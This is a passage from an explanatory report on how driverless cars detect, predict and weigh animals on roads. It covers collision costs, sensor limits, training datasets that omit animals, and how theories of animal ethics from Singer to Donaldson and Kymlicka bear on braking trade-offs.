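Harm to people makes up about half the cost of a deer or elk collision and two-thirds of the cost of a moose collision. The animal's value makes up about a quarter of the cost for deer and moose, and 38 per cent for elk. Including that value can decide whether an agency builds anything. For example, a road with 1.8 deer collisions per km per year qualifies only if the agency counts the deer's value.

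Some of the inputs are questionable. Huijser and colleagues seem to have swapped the costs of an elk injury and a moose injury, though correcting this changes the totals by only about 2 per cent. They also use the elk's passive use value for the moose. The discount rate matters more, because an agency pays for construction first and the savings come later. At 7 per cent the break-even rate for deer rises to 2.6, and at 1 per cent it falls to 1.1.

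The injury rates are another weak point. The model uses a rate of 5 injuries per 100 deer collisions, based largely on reported crashes. Wyoming's road crews remove about 6,000 carcasses a year, but only about 2,400 collisions are reported. An agency that applies the full $19,089 to every carcass will therefore probably overstate the harm to people.

The method is meant for road budgets, but it implies a weight for animals. Dividing $5,075 for a deer by $11.6 million for a human death gives a deer a weight of about 0.0004, so one human death counts as much as the deaths of roughly 2,300 deer. The equivalent number is about 420 for elk and fewer than three for grizzly bears, which are valued at $4.2 million each. If a car used the deer's weight, avoiding a 50 per cent chance of killing a deer would justify adding a risk of about 1 in 4,600 that a person dies, before counting the benefit to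 passengers of missing the deer.

However, passive use value would be a strange weight to use for that purpose, because it measures how much people care that a kind of animal exists. A grizzly's value on this measure is more than 800 times a deer's, but that doesn't mean it suffers 800 times as much when a car hits it. For cattle, horses and burros, the researchers put a question mark instead of a passive use value, and the totals include no cost for the animal's death.

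Most US state transport agencies left the animal's value out of their benefit-cost analyses, according to *Cracking the Code to Benefit-Cost Analysis for Wildlife-Highway Mitigation Projects* (Basting, Kintsch and colleagues, 2019). Others used the animal's value to hunters or the sum that state law sets for killing one illegally. Wyoming used the legal sum, counting $4,000 for a mule deer and $11,600 for injuries and damage. Colorado's transport department worked with Basting and colleagues to estimate what deer and elk are worth to the public, using a technique for pricing things that nobody buys or sells.

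### What a driverless fleet could add

Most roads will never have an underpass, but fleet software might help on them. Tran and colleagues mention a "wildlife priority mode" for driverless cars as one of the more forward-looking ideas in the literature. Cars in this mode could use maps of collision hot spots, slow down at certain times, avoid some roads and pass on warnings. These are proposals, and the measurements that follow come from roads with human drivers.

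Collisions cluster by place as well as by hour and season. The risk is higher where roads cut through habitat, especially near waterways, according to *Bella and Charlie Are Not the Problem*, a paper on wildlife rescue in New South Wales. But maps of collision hot spots usually depend on crash reports, and reporting rules differ. A fleet of cars with sensors could also record near misses and live animals beside the road, including small species that never appear in insurance claims. The map would still have gaps where the cars seldom drive or their sensors miss animals.

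Slowing down automatically is the most promising of these ideas because a driverless car set to drive at 55 mph will do so, which removes the problem that spoiled the Wyoming experiment. Driving at 55 mph instead of 70 adds about 2 minutes 20 seconds to every 10 miles. But a few slow cars won't protect deer from the rest of the traffic while most other drivers still travel at 66 mph.

Routing vehicles away from animals can work on a small scale, as when Avride stopped testing on streets around a lake. A fleet could do the same near a toad pond for the few weeks of the breeding season. Whether this saves animals overall depends on which roads the cars use instead. In Wyoming, reported collisions peak on roads with 10,000 to 13,000 vehicles a day, according to the US Geological Survey. They decline on busier roads, probably because animals stop trying to cross. Moving cars from a busy road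 to a quiet one could therefore increase collisions on both.

Putman and Langbein note that several manufacturers are developing in-vehicle warnings that could connect to roadside detectors. Driverless cars could also warn each other about deer. A car approaching a bend could then slow gently before its own sensors can detect the deer, and avoid surprising the driver behind. The deer may have left by the time the next car arrives, so designers would have to decide how long a warning lasts and how much delay from false alarms is acceptable.

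### Quieter and steadier traffic

Animals also respond to traffic, so driverless cars that drive differently from people may change when animals cross the road. Many driverless cars are electric, and guide dogs have difficulty judging the speed and distance of quiet vehicles. The effect of quieter engines is probably greatest in towns, because tyres make much of the noise at highway speeds. The experts that Tran and colleagues interviewed did not know how animals would adapt to driverless cars over time.

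The evidence on gaps between vehicles is better. Using thermal video, the Northern Rockies Conservation Cooperative found that mule deer need a gap of 60 seconds to cross safely 90 per cent of the time. Crossing starts to get difficult above 60 vehicles an hour and is unsafe for both deer and drivers above 120. The Nature Conservancy's *Reducing the Speed Limit Won't Make Roads Safer for Wildlife* (2020) reports that, in the speed-limit experiment, the number of cars mattered more to the deer than the posted limit did.

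Steady traffic could therefore be worse for deer than irregular traffic. If 120 cars an hour pass at equal intervals, every gap is 30 seconds and a deer never gets the minute it needs. If the same cars arrive at random, about one gap in seven is longer than a minute. If they travel in convoys of ten, two seconds apart, the road is clear for more than four and a half minutes between convoys. A fleet operator could run its cars in convoys at night in the migration season, although a deer that stepped into the path of one would force up to ten closely spaced cars to brake.

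## How a machine detects an animal and predicts its movement

When a deer steps out ahead of a driverless car, the sensors record it as a patch of pixels or a cluster of distance measurements. Detection software draws a box around the patch and attaches a label, such as "animal", with a confidence score. Tracking software links the boxes over time to work out the deer's speed and direction. Prediction software estimates where the deer could be over the next few seconds, and planning software uses that estimate to decide whether to brake. Some companies train a single network to do several of these steps, but the car still has to detect the deer before it can predict the deer's path.

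### What each sensor can pick up

Cameras need light and contrast. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that a camera relies on light reflected from objects, and a grey animal on grey tarmac at night provides little light or contrast. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, notes that headlights mostly pick out reflective things such as road signs, while dark clothing and debris are harder for a camera to notice. Dull fur is presumably harder to notice too.

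Lidar sends out its own laser pulses and times their return to measure an object's distance and shape, so it works as well at night as during the day. Radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures speed. Thermal cameras record the heat a warm body gives off, so they don't depend on street lamps or headlights.

| Sensor | Darkness | Range and animal size | Space beside and beneath the vehicle |
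|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Weak without light and contrast | Fine detail at long range in daylight, much less at night | Covers the sides if mounted there |
| Lidar | Unaffected | Few laser points land on a small or distant animal | A roof unit misses the ground next to the bodywork |
| Radar | Unaffected | Long range, but coarse detail and weak echoes from small animals | Units in the bumpers and side panels cover nearby ground |
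| Thermal camera | Works well if the animal is warmer than the road | Small animals fill few pixels at a distance | Covers only the direction it faces |

How well a lidar detects an animal depends on both the animal's size and its distance. If the beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the gap between neighbouring beams is about 35 cm at 50 m, so at most one beam hits a cat 25 cm tall, while two or three hit a deer 80 cm tall. At 15 m the gap is about 10 cm, and two or three beams hit the cat as well. With hard braking and a delay of 0.2 s, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 15 m, but at 100 km/h it needs 54 m. The slower car can therefore wait until several beams hit the cat and still stop in time, whereas the faster one would have to brake after a single beam hit.

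The car's own body can also hide animals close to it. For example, a roof sensor 2 m above the road and 2 m behind the front edge of a 1 m high bonnet cannot detect the road within 2 m of the front of the car, and a cat 25 cm tall is completely hidden within 1.5 m. Lower sensors can cover this area, but they don't help once an animal walks under the car, as KitKat did. The car then needs a sensor underneath, or software that records that the animal is there and keeps the car stopped until it comes out. A cat may leave on a side where no sensor detects it, so the designers must decide how long the car should wait.

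### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Waymo's sixth-generation cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Popa's *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (2026). Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and, in 2022, the ultrasonic sensors that measure short distances around the car. It has never sold a car with lidar, and its Cybercab relies on eight cameras. Cost is part of the reason. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car.

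Elon Musk has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which one to trust when they disagree. That is a real engineering problem, but the disagreement is useful when the camera software has classed a grey kitten as empty road. A lidar reading of something 15 cm high is then a reason to check the camera data again.

Musk's other answer is better processing. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, he told a commenter that ordinary cameras can work very well in the dark once AI analyses the photon counts. This claim has some merit. If a pixel of road collects 100 photons on average and a pixel of kitten 110, the difference of 10 is about the same as the random variation in one pixel. Summed over 100 pixels, the difference grows to 1,000 photons but the random variation only to about 100,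 so the kitten stands out.

Roads aren't uniform. Musk mentioned "tar seams" in the interview that Ghanamma reports, and a seam or a repair can easily be 10 per cent lighter or darker than the surface around it. The software needs shape or movement to determine whether a pale patch is a kitten, because a more precise photon count isn't enough.

Tesla's release notes for version 14.3.1 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, list better vision in poor visibility and a 20 per cent faster reaction time (Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7*). According to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6*, Tesla also improved how the software handles small animals by training it on harder examples and "adding rewards for better proactive safety". In this kind of training, the software tries actions and gets a score for each, so a reward for slowing near an animal makes slowing more likely. Tesla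 has not published how large the rewards are.

The night-time update that Musk promised for the robotaxis in October 2026 may be part of version 15 of Full Self-Driving, which reached some customers in November. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla calls this version better at spotting small animals and shares its improved vision software with the robotaxis. Tesla also advertised a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions but didn't give the starting figure, and nobody outside the company yet knows how many more small animals the cars detect.

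This weakness in poor visibility also matters for people's safety. US regulators opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which Teslas using Full Self-Driving had driven into sun glare, fog or dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Sensors that work in these conditions would protect pedestrians as well as pets, so designers don't have to justify the cost by the benefit to animals alone.

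### Animals in the training data

A detector learns from images in which people have drawn and labeled boxes around objects. Public driving datasets contain few animals, and researchers often discard those. KITTI, an early German dataset, scores detectors only on cars, pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Single-Stage Object Detection from Top-View Grid Maps on Custom Sensor Setups* (2020).

The larger *nuScenes* (2019), recorded in Boston and Singapore, has labels for 23 categories. One of these is "animal", which covers both kittens and moose. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that the dataset's standard detection test uses only 10 categories, and animals are not among them. Only 11.6 per cent of the labelled frames were recorded at night.

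Two later studies used nuImages, a companion set of photographs with an animal category, and both removed that category. *SalienDet* (2023) cited the very small number of examples. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) called animals infrequent in driving, but it kept trailers, which had 3,285 training labels compared with about 203,000 for cars. *DrivIng* (2026), a new dataset, labelled animals as one of 12 categories but left them out of its detection test because there were too few.

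Each decision is reasonable for a researcher who wants reliable statistics, since a score based on a handful of dogs means little. Together they let a detector miss every animal without losing any points. Including animals would noticeably lower that detector's score. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes a scoring method in which half the nuScenes score is an average over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. If a detector averages 0.70 on the ten existing categories and scores zero on animals, adding animals lowers that average to 0.64 and the overall score by about 0.03.

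Even then, the test would overlook some failures because it excludes any object that returned no lidar or radar signal. The cat sitting between two beams at 50 m would not count as a miss.

Companies train on their own recordings, which are far larger, so these datasets are better evidence of researchers' habits than of a Waymo's abilities. But unusual events are scarce in any record of ordinary driving. In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) began a list of hazards from 588 crash reports and found that the reports clustered around a few causes. They added cases from news headlines and personal experience, and recommend simulating unusual events.

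Thermal images are even scarcer. *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes infrared images as expensive to collect and label, and tests whether artificial ones can replace them in training. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (2025) proposes a system in which a car with a thermal camera warns its driver and other vehicles as soon as it detects a deer.

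### Telling one species from another

Wildlife researchers have much more detailed labels than car makers do. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a detector for British wildlife trained on 48,165 labelled animals, including 2,131 hedgehogs, in 28 classes. The images come mostly from camera traps, which are stationary and photograph animals that pass close by. A car's camera moves, and its software has to recognise a hedgehog from much further away.

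Recognition can go wrong even with good photographs. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) tested an existing image-recognition network on ten pictures each of 90 species. In the listed results, the network correctly identified a badger, a bison and a wild boar, but it labeled a bat as a hummingbird and a beetle as a honeycomb. Other answers did not match the official label but were reasonable, such as "gazelle" for an antelope and "brown bear" for a bear.

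These examples show why a single accuracy figure can be misleading. A network can only assign labels it learned in training, so it gives any other animal the closest label it has. A car maker that wanted to give antelopes a certain weight would also have to apply that weight to animals the software labels "gazelle".

### What road videos show

Fifteen of the 39 videos that Tran and colleagues analysed involve road vehicles, mostly Teslas and Waymos. Several Teslas slowed, braked or changed course for deer, bears and smaller animals. Waymo's cars appeared to detect dogs reliably, whether with their owners or roaming alone. But Teslas hit two stationary deer at night, and one driver reported taking over because the car had not detected two dogs at the roadside.

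The videos also show that the dashboard display doesn't reliably show what the software has detected. One Tesla steered around a dead animal that never appeared on its screen, so the driving software must have registered an obstacle. Waymo's display showed dogs as moving white dots. The deer that Tesla's display drew as a bird, a cat or a pedestrian may therefore have had a different label, or none, in the software that controlled the brakes. If that software did use the same labels, mistaking the deer for a pedestrian would be the safest error for the deer, and mistaking it for a small bird would be the most dangerous.

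### Why animals are harder to predict than pedestrians

Most pedestrians walk at a steady pace, keep to pavements and crossings, and look before stepping out. Animals do few of these things, and many can accelerate much faster. Suppose a pedestrian and a dog are each standing 2 m from a car's lane, and the car will reach them in 1.5 s. If the pedestrian accelerates towards the lane at 1.5 m/s², they will cover 1.7 m and still be outside it when the car arrives. The dog, accelerating at up to 5 m/s², could cover as much as 5.6 m, so it could be anywhere in the lane or just beyond it.

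Species also move differently. One expert told Tran and colleagues that kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, while cassowaries, which are large flightless birds, tend to follow set paths. Knowing the species can therefore improve a prediction even if the car gives every species the same weight. Knowing a species' habits can also save money. The expert's team had used thermal cameras alongside ordinary ones before learning that cassowaries aren't active at night.

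Volvo's Large Animal Detection System used radar and machine learning to identify animals by their size, distance and movement. In 2017 Volvo said that the system misjudged the distance to kangaroos because it used the ground as a reference, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed further away than it was. For example, if a camera is 1.4 m above the road and a kangaroo 30 m away has its feet half a metre off the ground, the feet line up with a point on the road 47 m away. When the kangaroo lands, its apparent distance drops by 17 m in a fraction of a second. Measuring the distance directly by radar or lidar avoids this error, but the system must still predict where the next hop will go.

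A cat that has nearly crossed the road may also get scared and run back in front of the car, so software that predicts it will keep going would treat the lane as clear too early. One deer leaving the road is weak evidence that the road is clear, because others in its herd may be following. Tracking software can also mix up similar-looking animals when they pass in front of one another, and may assign one deer's speed to another.

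A dog's movement is hard to predict because it depends heavily on whether the dog is leashed, and a leash is thin and hard to detect. A dog on a 2 m leash can't get more than 2 m from its owner's hand, but a loose dog can be in the road within a second. A car that treats every dog as loose will slow down for every dog walker on the pavement, while one that treats every dog near a person as leashed will sometimes pass a loose dog too fast. In September 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin hit a dog that had run into the road, though the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the dog ran off and looked unhurt.

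A car doesn't need to predict a deer's exact path to avoid it. It can work out the whole area the deer could reach and slow down enough to stop before entering it, though this delays the car whenever a deer is standing on the verge and stays there. In a Reddit post that Tran and colleagues collected, a user argued that deer are so erratic that avoiding them may be virtually impossible. That may be right for a car that keeps up its speed until it can predict the deer's path.

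### What mistakes do to a weighting

This table uses invented numbers to show how labelling errors affect a rule that gives different animals different weights. Each row shows how the software labels 100 objects of one kind.

| On the road | Labelled "person" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "fox" | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crouching children | 95 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 dogs | 0 | 65 | 30 | 5 |
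| 100 foxes | 0 | 35 | 58 | 7 |

Suppose designers weight a dog's death at 0.001 of a person's and a fox's at 0.0002. Suppose also that the detector labels 65% of dogs as dogs and 30% as foxes, labels 35% of foxes as dogs and 58% as foxes, and gives the rest no weight. A dog then receives an average weight of 0.65 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.0002, or 0.00071, and a fox receives 0.35 × 0.001 + 0.58 × 0.0002, or about 0.00047. The designers intended dogs to count five times as much as foxes, but dogs count only about one and a half times as much. Better detection would help dogs more than raising the intended ratio from five to six.

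Mistakes about children matter far more. This car would label 3 in 100 crouching children "dog" and give them a thousandth of the proper weight. Suppose it meets 20 dogs and 10 foxes for every crouching child. For every 100 crouching children, it then labels 3 children, 1,300 dogs and 350 foxes "dog", so about one "dog" in 550 is a child. The chance of a child contributes 0.0018 to the expected weight of anything labelled "dog", and the chance of a real dog or fox contributes 0.0008. More than two-thirds of the reason to brake for a "dog" is therefore that it might be a child, and that part remains even if the designers give animals no weight.

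When a system cannot identify an object with certainty, a cautious design treats it as the most protected thing it could plausibly be. If the object might be a child, the car responds as it would to a child. If it is certainly an animal but could be a dog or a fox, the car gives it the same protection as a dog.

"Plausibly" needs a numerical cut-off, because without one the car would brake hard for every carrier bag and endanger the motorcyclist behind. In the example, treating every "dog" as a child raises its weight from 0.0026 to 1, almost 400-fold, which would justify very dangerous braking. Designers could apply the cautious rule in full to low-risk responses, such as easing off or waiting at the kerb, and use the probabilities when the response puts people at risk.

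Easing off early also gives the car more time to gather and use better evidence before it must decide whether to brake hard. When the distance to the object halves, the object fills twice as many pixels from top to bottom, and about twice as many lidar beams hit it.

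## What theories of animal ethics say about the trade-off

Suppose a driverless car has correctly identified a dog on the road ahead, and another car is close behind. Braking hard would cut the chance that the dog dies from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. It would also add a 1 in 1,000 chance that the driver behind suffers a painful neck injury, and a 1 in a million chance that this driver dies. These figures are made up, but in many real cases the animal also faces a large risk and the person a small one.

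Braking lowers the dog's chance of dying by 80 percentage points and raises the driver's by 1 in a million. The risk to the driver's life alone justifies not braking only if one human death is at least as bad as the deaths of 800,000 dogs. The 1 in 1,000 risk of a neck injury alone justifies it only if one such injury is at least as bad as the deaths of 800 dogs. If the vehicle behind is a motorcycle, and hard braking adds a 1 in 50 chance that the rider dies, the threshold for a human death falls to 40 dogs, and philosophers who all care about dogs may disagree about what the car should do.

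The animal could also be a hedgehog, which nobody owns, or a rat, which most cities treat as a pest. Or it could be an ocelot in Texas, where few of these wild cats are left.

### Equal consideration of interests

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that similar interests count equally, whatever the species. In a 1985 review in The New York Review of Books, he imagined an experiment that would hurt a pig as much as it would hurt a human. He argued that, if nothing else differed, it would be wrong to choose the pig on the grounds that a pig's suffering counts for less. Singer calls such discrimination speciesism, by analogy with racism.

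Equal consideration allows some lives to be more valuable than others. If a dog and a person are in similar pain from a crushed pelvis, their pain counts equally. But the person may have more to lose by dying, because they would benefit more from continued life or because death would end plans and hopes that a dog doesn't have. Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by their total effect on the wellbeing of everyone affected. He can therefore consider a human's death worse than a dog's without discounting the dog's interests because of its species. In the case with the car behind, the dog will probably die if the car doesn't brake, while braking creates a small risk that the driver will get a sore neck, so the car should brake.

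A hedgehog's pain counts as much as similar pain in a dog, although a dog's death may also distress its owner. A broken leg hurts a rat just as much when people consider it a pest. An ocelot's rarity matters only through its effects on beings that can feel, such as people who would be sorry to lose the species.

Singer and Yip Fai Tse, a researcher on AI and animals, apply this view to driverless cars in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*. They argue that business incentives protect only some animals. Killing a pet damages a company's image, and hitting a large animal damages the car and may hurt passengers, but a company has no comparable reason to avoid a pigeon or a squirrel.

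They also answer the objection that cars have always killed animals. In their view this was always an ethical problem, since people could have driven more slowly or stayed off the road at dusk. They allow that ordinary driving might be defensible where a human driver couldn't avoid an animal without placing a larger burden on people. But they argue that this excuse is weaker for a machine that detects animals earlier and brakes sooner, and that its makers have a responsibility that human drivers did not. A company that could greatly reduce animal suffering with little burden on people, but chose not to, would be acting indefensibly. They add that self-driving is probably the last form of driving. If people come to accept that these cars may hit animals as often as human drivers do, changing that norm later could be hard.

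The argument is strongest where the machine can already avoid hitting an animal. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the machine stopped in time at 90 km/h and the human driver did not. It is still uncertain whether a machine can avoid a grey kitten at night. In that case, the argument supports a duty to improve the sensors or drive more slowly, and a company can reasonably ask how much it must spend.

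Critics also object that equal consideration demands too much. During the crab migration on Christmas Island, a short drive can kill hundreds of crabs, and Singer and Tse think a driverless car should refuse to run over them even if the law allows it. But if insects can suffer, a car that took their interests seriously might hardly be able to drive anywhere in summer. Nobody would buy it, and its maker would lose customers to less scrupulous companies. Singer and Tse therefore suggest that cars should first learn to identify all mid-sized vertebrates, and then small ones. They expect a backlash if invertebrates come next, because invertebrates are much harder to detect and people care about them less.

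Adding up interests can also count against animals. If slowing down near a toad pond delays 5,000 passengers by 20 seconds each, they lose nearly 28 hours in total. A utilitarian has to weigh that time against the toads' lives, even though no passenger would notice the delay.

The British philosopher Mary Midgley raised a different objection. Parents would save their own children first from a burning building, and people may have a similar natural preference for their own species. Singer replied that people can resist this preference, so they can ask whether they should, and that some people would define "our own" by race. His reply shows that a preference isn't justified just because it is natural. It doesn't rule out all partiality, since most people still think parents may save their own children first, so someone could defend giving humans extra weight. But that weight would have to be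 enormous to justify not braking for an animal when the risk to the driver behind is 1 in a million.

### Rights and the lifeboat

Tom Regan rejected Singer's utilitarianism. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (1985) argued that all "subjects-of-a-life" have equal inherent value, regardless of how pleasant their lives are or how useful they are to others. These are beings with desires, memory, emotions and a sense of the future, whose lives can go well or badly for them. Regan held that they have an equal right to respectful treatment, so it is wrong to harm one merely because others would benefit. He called for the total abolition of animal use in science and of commercial animal farming.

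Regan was confident that mammals past infancy qualify for rights, and less sure about other animals. In his view, an adult dog, hedgehog, rat and ocelot therefore have equal rights. The ocelot's rarity gives it no extra rights, because rights belong to individuals, not species.

In Regan's theory, two beings can have equal inherent value even though death harms one of them more. He thought a dog's death is not as bad as a person's. He imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can carry only four. All will die unless one goes overboard, and Regan thought it should be the dog. Death harms an individual by ending its opportunities for satisfaction, and he believed that any of the four people would lose more of these than the dog.

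Regan added that it would be right to throw a million dogs overboard to save the people. He compared harms one individual at a time instead of adding them up, because no individual suffers the sum of a million losses. Abbate quotes his "worse-off principle" in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*. Under this principle, if one option would leave a person or animal worse off than the alternative would leave anyone else, we should protect that individual, however many others lose something smaller.

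Regan defended this principle in a letter to The New York Review of Books (1985), insisting that it applies in both directions. If death harmed a dog more than it harmed each of a million humans, he argued, it would not be wrong to throw the humans overboard to save the dog. When the harms are comparable, he favoured overriding the rights of the few rather than the many. By that reasoning, a car that must hit either one dog or three should hit the one.

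The worse-off principle can favour the dog in the case with the car behind. A neck injury is a smaller harm than the dog's death, and Regan held that nobody may insist on being spared a smaller harm if that would cause a larger one to someone else. Even if 50 drivers would each get a sore neck, their injuries would not add up to a harm worse than the dog's death.

The principle is harder to apply to the chance that a person dies, because it compares harms and gives little guidance on risks. It is more plausible to discount each harm by its probability than to count any risk of a human death as a human death. If any risk counted that way, a 1 in a million risk would outweigh the lives of any number of dogs, and it would be wrong to drive to a restaurant, since the trip puts other people at some risk of death. With discounting, the car should brake in the case where another car is behind it,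 but the motorcycle case depends on how much more a person loses by dying than a dog does, and Regan gave no figure for that.

Singer doubted that Regan could rank lives by their opportunities for satisfaction and still call their inherent value equal. In *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, Edwards agrees that Regan abandons his own principles in the lifeboat case, but thinks Regan was right to do so and should give up the claim that inherent worth is equal. Regan could reply that a being's inherent value is separate from the value of its experiences. But as Singer pointed out, inherent value then makes no visible difference to who is thrown overboard.

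Abbate argues that Regan should keep the view that individuals have equal inherent value but stop ranking their lives. In 2004 Regan wrote that the highest satisfaction comes from thinking impartially about moral choices, which only rational beings can do. Abbate objects that this gives less value to the lives of people who find more satisfaction in caring for others and of oppressed people who have fewer opportunities. Regan also thought that a woman's death in her prime was a greater harm than the death of her senile mother. A designer who used Regan's scale to rank dogs below people would need a reason not to use it to rank pedestrians against each other.

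Singer also asked why, if we may throw the dog overboard, we may not experiment on it to save human lives. Regan answered that laboratories force animals to run risks they would not otherwise face, whereas the dog in the lifeboat shares a danger that nobody's wrongdoing created. Singer then imagined a fatal virus that infects both dogs and people. This danger is also shared, so Regan would have to allow lethal experiments on a million infected dogs to save one person, which is more than a utilitarian would allow. This seriously undermines Regan's claim to oppose all harmful experiments, but his distinction between shared and imposed danger is still useful for thinking about roads.

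### Graded moral status

Singer and Regan think equally strong interests or rights count equally, regardless of species. Shelly Kagan disagrees in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He argues that animals count morally but have a lower status than people, so if a dog and a person suffer equally severe harm, the harm to the person is morally worse. Sebo (2019), reviewing Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less*, contrasts this hierarchy with "unitarianism", the view that there is only one kind of moral status.

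The two views can lead to different decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a person loses 20 times as much wellbeing by dying as a dog does. A unitarian who adds up losses would then treat one human death as equal to 20 dogs' deaths. If Kagan gave the dog a tenth of a person's status, one human death would equal 200 dogs' deaths. With another car behind, the threshold is 800,000 dogs, so both should want the car to brake. With the motorcycle behind, the threshold is 40, so the unitarian should want the car to brake and Kagan should not. Real disagreements are less clear-cut, partly because estimates vary widely on how good or bad an animal's experiences can be.

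One of Kagan's main arguments relies on the common view that, in fairness, benefits should go first to those who are worse off. A mouse's life presumably contains much less wellbeing than a person's, so if mice had the same status as people, fairness would require people to transfer huge amounts of resources to mice. Kagan thinks this is absurd and concludes that mice have weaker claims. A unitarian can reply that fairness requires no such transfer, perhaps because a mouse is badly off only if its life goes badly by the standards of a mouse's life.

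Kagan bases moral status on mental capacities, such as the ability to plan and to form complex preferences. A dog may therefore rank somewhat above a hedgehog, but an animal's status doesn't depend on whether it is owned, rare or a pest. Kagan also suggests using a few broad levels of status in practice instead of an exact scale, which would suit a machine that often confuses similar species, such as foxes and dogs.

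If moral status depends on mental capacities, humans whose severe cognitive impairments leave them with capacities similar to a dog's might have only a dog's status. To avoid this, Kagan gives extra status to beings who could have been persons, even if they never will be. Critics object that it is hard to see why properties so remote from an individual's actual abilities should affect their status.

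Sebo accepts nearly all of Kagan's arguments but rejects the conclusions because he disagrees with Kagan's method for reaching them. There is good reason to be cautious about arguments that rest on what seems absurd, since people who benefit from ranking animals low may find equal treatment absurd for that reason alone.

One can also rank rights instead of welfare. In *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, Warren (1987) accepts that some animals have moral rights but rejects Regan's claim that these are as strong as human rights. On such a view, the dog's right is strong enough to justify a tiny risk of injury to the driver behind, but probably not a 1 in 50 chance of killing the motorcyclist.

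### Duties that come from persons

Immanuel Kant thought that animals have no moral claims of their own. According to *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2023), he held that cruelty to animals was wrong only because it makes people more likely to be cruel to one another. The philosopher Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that morality consists of rules that rational people could agree to live by. Animals cannot take part in such an agreement, so they have no direct standing under its rules. People would still agree to protect pets, because owners love them, and to condemn wanton cruelty, because it reveals a bad character.

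These views have the advantages that nobody has to work out what a hedgehog feels to set the rules, and that the rules rest on reasons all the people who must follow them could accept. The owner's attachment would probably justify braking for the dog when only a car is behind. Some people's wish for ocelots to survive would justify braking for the ocelot, but few people would speak up for the rat.

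This is close to existing attitudes toward many wild animals. The MIT Press Reader's *What if Every Roadkill Had a Memorial?* quotes the anthropologist Jane Desmond's conclusion that most people in the United States see little value in animals that die on roads, partly because the animals are "unowned" and are neither pets nor livestock.

Driverless cars create a difficulty for Kant's argument, because when an empty robotaxi runs over a rat, there is no driver who could become more callous. A defender can answer that engineers chose the car's behaviour in advance, and that deciding to ignore rats may make the engineers callous or show that they already are. Passengers who feel the bump may also become hardened to it. But these are weak reasons to protect an animal whose death nobody notices.

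Coghlan and Parker describe a broader objection, the argument from species overlap. Some humans have mental abilities similar to those of sentient animals, and we think these humans' interests matter, so it is inconsistent to ignore the animals because they lack reason. Carruthers replies that rational people would give every human full standing, since there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, and a society that left out people's children would be unstable. But then babies are protected because this keeps society stable, which seems the wrong reason. Mark Rowlands, another philosopher who treats morality as an agreement, thinks the people making it should choose rules without knowing which species they belong to. They would then want the rules to give animals some protection, in case they turned out to be animals themselves.

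Christine Korsgaard argues that Kant drew the wrong conclusion from his own theory. When people pursue food, comfort or freedom from pain, they treat these things as worth pursuing and expect others to respect that. But these things are good for people because people are animals, not because they can reason. To be consistent, people must accept that what is good for other animals matters too. The moral laws that people make can protect a dog even though it cannot make such laws itself.

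Korsgaard also doubts that it makes sense to call people more important than animals. Anything important is important to someone, and a dog's life is as important to the dog as a person's life is to that person. She is therefore suspicious of adding up goods across different creatures, and on this view even giving animals a weight makes little sense. But a designer still has to decide how hard the car brakes, and that decision will favour someone even if nobody calls it a comparison.

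*The Ark of Ends* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) discusses another recent Kantian proposal, Robert Hanna's view that animals are not all equal, but that people can bring any animal into the moral community as an "associate member" with a permanent right to life. Pets are the obvious candidates, and a hedgehog that nobody has taken in would presumably not be a member.

### Membership and place

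Hanna's proposal raises the question of whether an animal's relationship with people should affect its protection. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think it should. They hold that all sentient animals have basic rights, and that people have further duties to animals depending on where the animals belong. In their view, dogs and other domesticated animals are members of our society and should have something like citizenship, while wild animals form their own communities with a claim to their territory. "Liminal" animals, such as rats, pigeons and urban foxes, fall between these groups, living among people but not in their care.

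A dog, whether stray or pet, therefore deserves protection as a fellow member of society. The hedgehog and the rat are residents of the city. The ocelot has a claim because a road runs through its territory. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka compares the rights of wild animal communities to those of states, which outsiders may not burden unfairly, such as by polluting across borders. Roadkill is arguably a burden of this kind. Donaldson and Kymlicka list duties to share risks fairly, to avoid imposing harmful side effects on wild animals and to compensate for harm. A company could meet some of these duties by slowing its cars near crossings or by paying for fences and wildlife rescue.

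Donaldson and Kymlicka's categories can be hard to apply. Expósito Teixeira (2025), in *Liminal Animals*, finds it unclear which traits make an animal liminal on their account. He instead defines liminal animals as wild animals that live where there is significant human presence. A self-driving car could apply this definition much more easily, because a map can show that the car is in a city but not whether a fox depends on people's food.

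He also argues that people and institutions must both avoid harming these animals and help them, for example by treating injured ones. A car that has hit a fox might then have to stop and call a rescue service, even if it couldn't have avoided the collision.

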